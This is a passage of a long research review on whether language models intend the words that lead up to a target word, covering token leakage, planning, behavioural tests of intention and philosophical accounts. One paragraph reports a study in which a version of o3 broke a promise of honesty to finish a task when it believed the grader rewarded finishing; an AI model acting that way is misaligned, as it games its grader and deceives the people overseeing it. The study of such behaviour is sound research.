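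There is little evidence for this explanation. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait passes from teacher to student through tokens on which the two would make different predictions. When they left those tokens out of the training, the trait no longer passed to the student.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that had been present during training, the figure fell to 13%.

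These results are about training, whereas Huang and colleagues changed only the text given to a trained model. Tokens are entangled to some extent, since the arithmetic of the model's last step guarantees some overlap between them. But nobody has shown that the overlap is large enough to matter for "theory" and "relativity", and the fact that these words often appear together already explains that pair.

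### Breadcrumbs

In both leakage and collocation, words already in the text influence later ones. Researchers can often read upcoming words from a model's activations before it writes them, which someone who believes in intention might cite as evidence. The breadcrumbs hypothesis of Wu and colleagues offers a reason why this needn't involve preparation. After "Einstein's lecture, and", activations that represent physics would help the model predict the next few words, and they would still be useful when it came to "relativity".

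Their figures for GPT-2 support the case quite strongly. The measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ for the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The normal model reached 3.28, the model without a training signal from later tokens reached 3.40, and a version that could use only the current token reached 5.33. The model that was not trained to prepare for later tokens still got about 94% of the normal model's benefit from having earlier text.

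In a further test, Wu and colleagues took the normal model's activations for earlier tokens and trained a new model to use them only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, an improvement of 0.02 over the normal model. If preparing for later tokens had made the normal model much less accurate on the current one, the new model should have improved by more.

A more recent paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis in one experiment and complicates it in another. Rofin and colleagues studied features in Gemma 2, a Google model. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one thing. For each feature, they estimated how much it affected later predictions compared with the next one. They also trained a simple predictor to guess tokens a few steps ahead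 from the activations, and checked which features it relied on. If the activations predicted later tokens because the model had deliberately prepared for them, the predictor should have relied most on features that mainly affect later tokens, but it relied more on features that serve the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

But tiny models trained on children's stories did much worse when the signal from later tokens was cut off during training. Their loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, an increase about six times as large as in GPT-2. The models could learn simple syntax without preparing for later tokens, but apparently not coherent stories.

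This doesn't necessarily mean that the story models aimed at particular words. As Rofin and colleagues explain, many useful circuits need an early layer to record something that a later layer will use at another position, such as the circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a word and repeats what followed it. Without the training signal from later tokens, a model can learn such circuits only by accident. A model could therefore prepare a lot of general-purpose information without preparing for "relativity".

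How far ahead models plan doesn't settle the question either. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before a token mostly concerned the next few tokens in an artificial grammar task, but reached further ahead in a path-finding task. "Relativity" comes only two words after "theory", so even a model that plans only a few tokens ahead could have chosen "theory" in order to reach "relativity".

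### Why association doesn't exclude intention

All of this explains why the words work, but the model could still have chosen them for that reason. A person who wants to hint at relativity also relies on association, and "theory of" is a good hint because it brings "relativity" to mind. A model that picked words for their effect would have to pick ones with strong associations, so finding those associations isn't evidence against intentional choice.

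The selection example has the same limitation, because Cao and Vempala's equivalence between writing token by token and choosing a whole text applies here too. A second model could first choose whether to use "relativity", with a 7.35% probability of using it. If it chose to use the word, it would then write "theory of" 81.6% of the time and "principle of" 6.8% of the time. Otherwise, it would write those phrases 4.3% and 4.9% of the time. It would produce the same texts as often as the model without lookahead, so keeping the successes and rewording them would give identical results for both.

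Since the two models predict the same results, those results aren't evidence about which one is closer to LLaMA. The sceptic can fairly say that the experiment doesn't support intention, but would be wrong to say that it gives evidence against it.

It is also plausible that a model could choose a word because of what comes later. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely. Smaller models often got the article wrong, though those with 4 and 8 billion parameters had the beginnings of the same mechanism. LLaMA 2-7B is an older model from another family, so these results don't show whether it has a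 similar mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen also describe a case that they would not count. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it writes "is", but "Austin" probably plays no part in that choice, because "is" can be predicted without knowing the capital. "The theory of" is a similar case if LLaMA would write "theory" after a mention of Einstein just because texts about physicists often mention theories. But if LLaMA writes "theory" partly because "relativity" is already active, the word is more like "an", and association is only part of the explanation.

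## The view that intention shows in how behaviour changes when the outcome is fixed

Two models that write the same texts after one prompt may respond differently when the prompt changes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by how an agent's behaviour would change in a different situation, one where the outcome is guaranteed. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

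In general, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under that action too.

### Intended outcomes and side effects

Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be just as good for him, so he intended to collect the insurance. But if something else were going to destroy Alice's car, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, although he foresaw that he would.

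Lawyers call this narrow sense direct intent. A broader sense, indirect intent, also includes side effects that are almost certain, such as the destruction of the car. The difference matters for preceding tokens because "theory" could make "relativity" more likely as a side effect, just as Bob's fire destroys the car.

The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose a robot that has to fetch coffee gets beans before operating the espresso machine. If someone had already supplied the beans, the robot could skip that step and do just as well, so it intended to get the beans too. If a model wrote "the theory of" in order to reach "relativity", the phrase would count as intended for the same reason.

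The basic idea comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, they hold that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

### The formal condition

Ward and colleagues state their definition in a structural causal influence model, a diagram of variables with arrows showing what affects what. Some variables depend on chance, one is the agent's decision, and others are utilities, numbers that represent how good the result is for the agent. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for making the decision.

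Let $O$ be the outcomes in question, $Y$ a set of outcomes that includes $O$, and $W$ the chance circumstances in which we fix them. The agent intentionally causes $O$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}\Big],$$

and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would make this true. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in $Y$ turned out as they would have under $\pi$.

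Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurance is worth 10 to Bob, the trouble of lighting the fire takes away 1, and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire gives him 9 and doing nothing gives him 0. If we fix the insurance payment, doing nothing gives him 10, which is at least 9, so he intended the payment. If we fix only the destruction of the car, doing nothing still gives him 0. Fixing both would also satisfy the inequality, but the payment alone is enough, and the set must be minimal, so it excludes the destruction of the car.

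The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons to act, and removing one of them may not change what the agent does. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of the two were going to die anyway, Louis would still gain 50 by planting the bomb, so if we fixed only one death at a time, we would have to conclude that he intended neither. He loses his reason to act only when we fix both deaths, so the minimal set contains both and he intended both.

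The circumstances $W$ account for luck. Suppose a recommendation algorithm shows addictive videos to keep people watching. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the videos keep playing no matter what the algorithm chooses, so the algorithm did not intend *that* viewing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intending to bring about a particular outcome, and this definition requires the outcome to be the best one possible. Ward and colleagues point out that if a sleeping user is the best result for the algorithm, then under this definition the algorithm intends the outcome in exactly the case it can't influence.

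### Judging intention from behaviour alone

To apply the formula, we need to know the agent's utilities and its beliefs about what causes what. Nobody knows these for LLaMA, or whether it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version. Write $\Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ for the policy the agent adopts in situation $\mathcal{M}$. It behaviourally intends the outcomes if fixing them changes its policy:

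$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi}\mid W}),$$

where the fixed set must again be minimal. An observer can check this by changing the situation and watching what the agent does.

They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it gets the highest expected utility available however we change the situation. It must also depart from its default policy only when doing so gives it strictly higher utility.

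To prove this, suppose fixing the outcomes makes the agent switch from $\pi$ to $\hat{\pi}$. The outcomes are fixed at the values $\pi$ would have produced, so $\pi$ is as good as before. An optimal agent would not switch to a worse policy, so $\hat{\pi}$ with the outcomes fixed must be at least as good as $\pi$, which is the inequality above.

Now suppose instead that the inequality holds. If $\hat{\pi}$ is strictly better once the outcomes are fixed, an optimal agent has to switch to it. If the two policies are equally good, an optimal agent could stay with $\pi$, but the assumption about strict gain rules this out because the agent gains nothing by departing from its default, $\hat{\pi}$.

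Without these assumptions, a change in behaviour may be weak evidence of intention. A thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room, so by the behavioural test it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that we can better model as rational agents.

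The test can also indicate that an outcome was not intended. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for running there. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

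### GPT-4 and the word "banana"

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4. That model is long out of date, but one of their test cases is close to the question about preceding tokens.

In one experiment, GPT-4 was told that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit, often used in smoothies, and invited the user to guess. The user's message was then changed to include the word, as in "Maybe a banana?", and GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a great choice. When the user suggested an apple instead, GPT-4 went back to hinting and described a tropical fruit that monkeys love.

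Here a model clearly used indirect words to reach a target word. The apple version is an important control because GPT-4 did not stop hinting when somebody named a different fruit. Word association can explain why "yellow" and "monkeys" are good hints for "banana", but it doesn't easily explain why the hints stopped, since association alone should make related words more likely once "banana" is in the text.

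In a harder version, the prompt included a rule that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote out a plan to get "monkey" first, hinted at it, and moved on to "banana" after the user said "monkey". By the definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

However, the prompt gave GPT-4 its goal, while nobody told LLaMA to reach "relativity". The GPT-4 case shows that a model can choose words for their effect on a later word when asked to, but not whether models do this unprompted.

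In another case, the goal came from training. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the message also said that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin if the user was not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

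They show only one exchange for each version, so these cases do not reveal how often GPT-4 would have behaved this way.

### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is approximately robustly optimal because it adapts to changes in its prompt and does well at many kinds of task. They admit in their conclusion that it is unclear how far this holds for language models. More recent evidence gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

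A robustly optimal agent needs consistent preferences, and the evidence on whether language models have them is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes one study that found widespread violations of the standard axioms of expected utility, though models did substantially better when they reasoned for longer. It also describes a study in which larger models largely satisfied the axioms.

Even consistent preferences may not guide what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. A single ranking for each model predicted about 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. Judges who could not see the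 promise preferred the piece written for the model's higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

The models could have written better, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor, but the promises had some effect, because promising to fund something harmful made the writing worse. If a model's stated preferences don't affect how well it writes an essay, we can't assume they are the utilities it maximises when it writes a sentence.

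The assumption about strict gain is probably further from the truth, because models often change their answers when nothing is at stake. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a small Gemini model labelled whether 1,000 work tasks were exposed to automation, and rewording the instructions changed 11% to 16% of the labels. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews survey experiments in which every model was sensitive to paraphrasing and answer order, although larger models were generally less so.

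There is some evidence in the other direction. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 prompts produced no reliable shift in four models' choices. But the paper compares overall rates, which can stay the same even if individual answers change in both directions.

A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of intention. Researchers need to compare how often the answer changes when they fix the outcome with how often it changes when they add a similar sentence that fixes something irrelevant. The banana game tests an irrelevant detail only once, with the apple.

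In a follow-up, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for consistent changes in behaviour across many multiple-choice questions. For example, the user might have a headache, and the model could suggest a painkiller, rest or alcohol. If the model suggested the painkiller, they added that the user had already taken one. The model scored a point for a helpful intention if it then switched to another helpful option.

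GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Mistral and Llama models had nearly perfect scores, and the smallest models did worst. Ward, Yang and colleagues also tested whether models intended to use unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a superior to get the superior's job. None of the models consistently used such means when they were needed and dropped them when they were not.

Averaging over many questions deals with random changes, but the small models may still have scored badly because they didn't understand the added sentence, so the test partly measures reading ability. A good score also has more than one explanation. People stop recommending painkillers to someone who has just taken one, and a model that accurately predicts what people write would do the same. Whether such a model has an intention, or only reproduces the pattern of people who do, depends partly on its inner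 states.

### When the added sentence changes more than the outcome

Ward and colleagues found a case in which their test seems to give the wrong answer. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the thing described, GPT-4 refused. Fixing the outcome had changed its behaviour, so by the test GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it.

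One explanation is that GPT-4 did not recognise the purpose of the instructions until the added sentence stated it, so the sentence changed the model's beliefs about its task. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known the purpose all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Ward and colleagues think that in this second case the teaching may have been intentional after all.

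Any test that works through the prompt has this problem. To guarantee an outcome for a language model, an experimenter usually has to state in the prompt that it has happened. The associations of the added words can also change the model's behaviour, as the experiments on semantic leakage showed, and the model may not treat the statement as true.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then gave both copies the same task. They kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise them as a test or disbelieve a false one.

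The task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they claimed that it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second.

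Training on documents can also have side effects. Højmark and colleagues suspect that their documents made honesty more prominent regardless of what the documents claimed. Comparing two copies of the model trained on matched documents should cancel out much of this effect. Their method changes what the model believes the grader rewards, whereas Ward and colleagues fix an outcome. It still shows how to test a model's reasons without stating the change in the prompt.

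Varying the situation in many ways also reduces the dependence on one sentence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes generating scenarios close to the original and adding more until the combined evidence is clear or a limit is reached.

### Measuring how strongly a model pursues a goal

The behavioural test gives a yes or no answer for a particular outcome, while other researchers measure goal-directedness, which is a matter of degree. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) proposes an index that combines purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, but leaves further validation to future work.

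Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from the difficulty that a model may fail because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. To separate these, they compare the model's score with the score it could have reached:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}.$$

Here $R$ is the model's average score, $R_0$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best score possible with the model's capabilities. The measure equals 1 for a model that uses its capabilities fully, even if those capabilities are poor.

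In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were unreliable, so it needed several. The researchers estimated its measuring ability with a separate task in which it only had to find the height of one block. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random towers.

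Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most models did not use their abilities fully, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

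This measure depends on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. It also requires the goal to be specified in advance. Everitt and colleagues stated the goal in the prompt and measured how well the model pursued it, so their method can't be used to find an unstated goal, such as reaching "relativity" while telling a story about Einstein.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the map did not significantly affect how well it did.

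In some maps, a locked door blocked the way and the key was elsewhere, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, and the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. They did not design this as a test of Ward and colleagues' definition, but it works as one. The model mostly stopped fetching the key when a clear path was guaranteed, so it had fetched the key to get through the door.

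On maps without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the useless key. On other maps, which had two equally short routes, one of them passing a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model can therefore pick up a key as a means to an end on one map and because of an association on another, and we can tell which only by changing the map.

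They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal in roughly the right area. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were. A purely behavioural test would count these moves as failures. But with only four directions to choose from, some of them would have been right on the reconstructed map by chance. Across all moves, the reconstructed map was also slightly worse than the real map at predicting what the model did.

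Arghal and colleagues made only a preliminary attempt to show that the model uses this information. When they copied in activations from a run with a different map, the model's moves changed only if they copied all the layers at once, and only at certain tokens. They describe the causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open challenge.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

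Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measurement is objective. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model of an agent fits a system, not a property the system has in itself.

We might call a mouse goal-directed if assuming that it wants cheese predicts its movements well. But we can always describe a goal in more detail, and many descriptions will fit the same movements. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. A similar problem arises for goals that depend on the outside world, since a mouse might find cheese by looking only for something yellow.

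Researchers can settle many of these questions by changing the situation. They can replace the cheese with bread, as Ward and colleagues replaced the banana with an apple. The switch to an apple rules out the goal of making the user name any fruit, but it can't rule out every narrower description, such as making the user say "banana" politely. Researchers may only need to separate the descriptions that matter for their question.

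Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a model helps, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

This experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. Separately trained networks can do the same thing with very different weights, so the result shows little about whether a single network's activations contain information about its goal. Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's approximate position from one model's activations, though this doesn't show that the model wanted to reach it. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms of behavioural measures as a reason to examine activations as well as behaviour.

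The calculations become even harder when several agents respond to one another, because each agent's best action depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect from it. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest observing agents in realistic simulations instead, without first deciding what their goals are. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

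Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives some support to the claim that the verdict depends on the observer. They imagine a man who chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and would please his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

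So whether a model intends something can depend on which alternatives we consider, but once we have chosen them, the answer no longer depends on who is asking. For the Einstein sentence, comparing "the theory of" with "the principle of" could give a different answer from comparing it with a story in which the student falls asleep.

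## The dispute over what inner state an intention requires

A behavioural test can show that a model writes something different once an outcome is certain. Many philosophers think an intention also involves something in the agent that explains the behaviour. They disagree about what that is, so their accounts would require quite different things of a model that writes "the theory of".

### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman

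Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), holds that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each purpose answers the question "Why?" about the action before it. The question doesn't apply if he answers that he wasn't aware of doing the action, because people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves.

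One could construct a similar series for the Einstein sentence, in which LLaMA wrote "theory" in order to write "theory of", and wrote that in order to reach "relativity". But one could do this for anything with a useful effect, including a thermostat. On Anscombe's account, LLaMA would also have to know, without rereading its own text, that it was heading for "relativity". If asked why it had written "theory", LLaMA could write an answer, but it might do so by interpreting the story as a stranger would.

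Anscombe also compares a shopper's list with a list that a detective makes while following the shopper. If the list and the shopping don't match, the shopper has bought the wrong thing, whereas the detective has written the wrong thing. A language model's probabilities resemble the detective's list in the first phase of training, because the model is corrected when they don't match the text. When the model writes, they resemble the shopper's list, because they determine what goes into the text.

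Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) adds a causal condition. Someone who acts for a reason wants something and believes the action will help to get it, and this want and belief cause the action. For LLaMA, that would require one state that favours "relativity" and another that represents "the theory of" as a way to reach it, and the two together would have to cause the model to produce the word "theory".

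They would also have to produce it in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His want and belief caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. Entangled tokens would be a similar case. If "relativity" raised the score of "theory" only because their lists of numbers overlap, it would cause "theory" without LLaMA using the word as a means. A researcher could check by making "the principle of" the better route, for example in a story where everyone calls it the principle of relativity. A model that picks words as means should switch, while an overlap between tokens would go on favouring "theory". (Simple copying from the story would also produce the switch.)

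Unlike Anscombe, Davidson doesn't require the agent to know that the action is succeeding. Someone who presses hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies may doubt that all ten are legible, but if they are, that person made them intentionally. So a model could intend to reach "relativity" even if it gives that word a low probability.

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as commitments. Someone who decides to take the nine o'clock train stops weighing whether to go, buys a ticket and turns down a meeting at half past nine. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the roles Bratman gives intentions. An agent with an intention has to work out how to achieve it, rejects other intentions that would conflict with it, and keeps track of whether the attempt is succeeding.

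A model that intended "relativity" in this sense would have settled on it before writing "theory", and would try again if it failed. If an experimenter changed its text to "the theory of music", such a model should look for another way to bring in relativity, whereas a model that only follows associations should keep writing about music. Huang and colleagues' samples can't show which of the two LLaMA does, because every sample ends at the answer.

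### Derived meaning and random draws

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which is broader than having an intention. The belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the rain, but it isn't an intention to do anything.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have only derived intentionality. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is only malfunctioning. Keshet considers language models similar to thermometers because they learn statistical patterns among words and their states mean nothing to the models themselves. Keshet concludes that models can't be morally responsible for what they write, but the paper's premises would also rule out intentions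 in the full sense.

On this view, "relativity" in LLaMA's story refers to relativity only because people use the word that way. LLaMA therefore could not have aimed at relativity as a topic, but it might still have aimed to produce the token. A person can learn which sounds lead up to the last word of a song in a language they don't speak, and a system could likewise write one word to reach another without understanding either.

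Philosophers also disagree about where derived meaning comes from. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes Steffen Koch's view that a model's names refer through a chain of communication leading back to the people who wrote the training text. The paper proposes instead that the designers' intentions are the source. Either source could give the word "theory" its meaning, but not its purpose in this sentence, because nobody who wrote about physics on the internet and nobody at Meta intended the word to lead to "relativity" here.

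The comparison with a thermometer depends partly on whether a model can be mistaken, and Millière and Buckner describe a way to find out. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether its activations encode the subject as plural, change them to encode it as singular, and see whether the model then writes the correct verb. If it does, the error probably came from a wrong representation rather than a general breakdown. Millière and Buckner add that the test needs a theory of what the activations are *supposed* to track. Keshet could answer that the meaning then comes from whoever supplies the theory.

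Keshet also denies that a model chooses its words, arguing that a random draw from its probabilities is not a decision and doesn't make the model the author of the result.

This is true of the draw, but it doesn't explain why "theory" had a high probability. Suppose a teacher wants to hint at relativity and tosses a coin to decide whether to mention clocks or trains. The coin determines which hint the students get, but the teacher still intends it as a hint. The argument also doesn't apply if Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which involves no chance.

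Keshet's more basic objection is that a model never treats anything as a reason and never takes an output as its own. Some reasoning systems write several candidate answers and keep the most frequent one, but in Keshet's view they select by a score and don't deliberate. Keshet does not describe an experimental result that would show otherwise, and holds that the right functional organisation would not be enough.

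### Shanahan's caution

Murray Shanahan worries about the words people use to describe models. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". Strictly, the model has answered a question about which words are likely to come next in human text. Saying that it "knows" who first walked on the Moon is convenient shorthand, but can mislead people into expecting everything else that knowledge involves in a person.

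Similarly, "LLaMA uses these words to reach the answer" is shorthand for "these words raise the answer's probability." Adding "intentionally" suggests further things that Huang and colleagues did not measure, such as that LLaMA would try again if it failed.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues use the game Twenty Questions as an example. A person who answers the questions thinks of an object at the start. A model may write that it has thought of one, but if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

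A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so a random draw can influence later words only by changing the text. LLaMA has nowhere else to store the result, so it can't pick "relativity" at random and write towards it without recording the choice in the text. If it had selected "relativity" before writing "theory", the text up to that point must have determined the selection, and LLaMA would select the same word every time it processed that text.

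### Interpretationism

Interpretationists think Keshet is looking for something extra that people don't have either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes their view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour and the behaviour is complex enough. On this view, what goes on inside the system is not directly relevant.

Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this view, held that one can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has goals and acts sensibly to achieve them. He called the third approach the intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance LLMs Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do.

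In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) builds on Dennett's approach and offers a reply to the argument about sampling. For List, a system makes choices if we have good explanatory reasons to treat it as an agent with goals, alternative courses of action and control over which one it takes. Its algorithms needn't be random, and its parts can be mechanical, since people's cells are mindless mechanisms too. List doesn't try to settle whether any current system meets these criteria.

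Word association and a goal of reaching "relativity" both predict that LLaMA will write "the theory of" in a story about Einstein, so assuming the goal adds nothing. An interpretationist should attribute the intention only if it predicts something that simpler explanations don't. Researchers could test this by barring the word "theory" and checking whether LLaMA finds another phrase that leads to "relativity", and another if they bar that one too. GPT-4 behaved this way when it changed its hints in the banana game, and a goal explains that better than word association does.

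According to Millière and Buckner, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald first proposed that a language model is a cultural technology without intentions, more like a library than a librarian, and that its words inherit their meaning from human text. This explains how models use existing names, but models also seem able to introduce new ones, for example for the parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. No human text gave these names their meaning, so something else must connect them to what they name. Lederman and Mahowald therefore turn to interpretationism. They suggest that if attributing beliefs and intentions to a model is the most tractable explanation of its behaviour, then the model has them, including the intention to name something. Jessica Pepp suggests instead that the model may only need a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind.

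"Relativity" is an old name, so the library view can explain its meaning in LLaMA's story without any intention. The case would be different if LLaMA had invented a theory, named it, and used the name consistently afterwards. Even then, this would be evidence of an intention to refer to something, not an intention to reach a word. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make a similar distinction in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They think a model's sentences express internal states with some meaning, and treat goal-directed planning as a separate matter.

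Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that referring might require only an implicit intention to use words as one's community does. They leave open whether models have even this, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. The warning is fair for reference, but it gives less support to the claim about "the theory of", because a child can finish a familiar phrase without having started it in order to reach the last word.

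Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than most interpretationists. According to Millière and Buckner, they argue that we are justified in saying that models answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. LLaMA was telling a story, so by the same reasoning it would have intended to tell one. But storytellers don't plan every phrase, so this wouldn't show that LLaMA wrote "the theory of" for the sake of "relativity".

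The main difficulty for interpretationism is that models behave inconsistently. Goldstein and Levinstein, citing Shanahan and colleagues, note that a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They consider two replies. One is that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different behaviour.

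The idea of separate agents fits the Einstein sentence better, since no user had asked LLaMA for relativity. The intention would then belong to an agent that existed for one short story, and the intention itself might last only two or three words. But the shorter an intention lasts, the fewer situations in which it could explain anything, so an interpretationist has less reason to attribute it.

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on action inconclusive. Systems that write software can break a goal into parts, follow a plan and revise it when it fails, which is much richer behaviour than LLaMA's. But the goals come from the user's prompt, current agents keep no memory between sessions, and the stages of training and prompting may produce a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

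### Internal states with the right role

Representationalists require an internal state that represents the goal and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to check whether models meet this standard, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. They argue that models do have internal representations, but are unsure whether these guide behaviour consistently enough to be beliefs or desires.

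In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams applies the representationalist standard to intentions. Williams compares two kinds of internal state with five features of intentions, and concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

One kind is the function vector, a pattern of activations that represents a task. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model will write "down". Researchers extracted the pattern for finding opposites and added it when the model's input was only the word "common", and the model wrote "rare". The other kind is the output feature, a state that makes the model more likely to write a particular word, such as the "rabbit" state in Anthropic's rhyming experiment.

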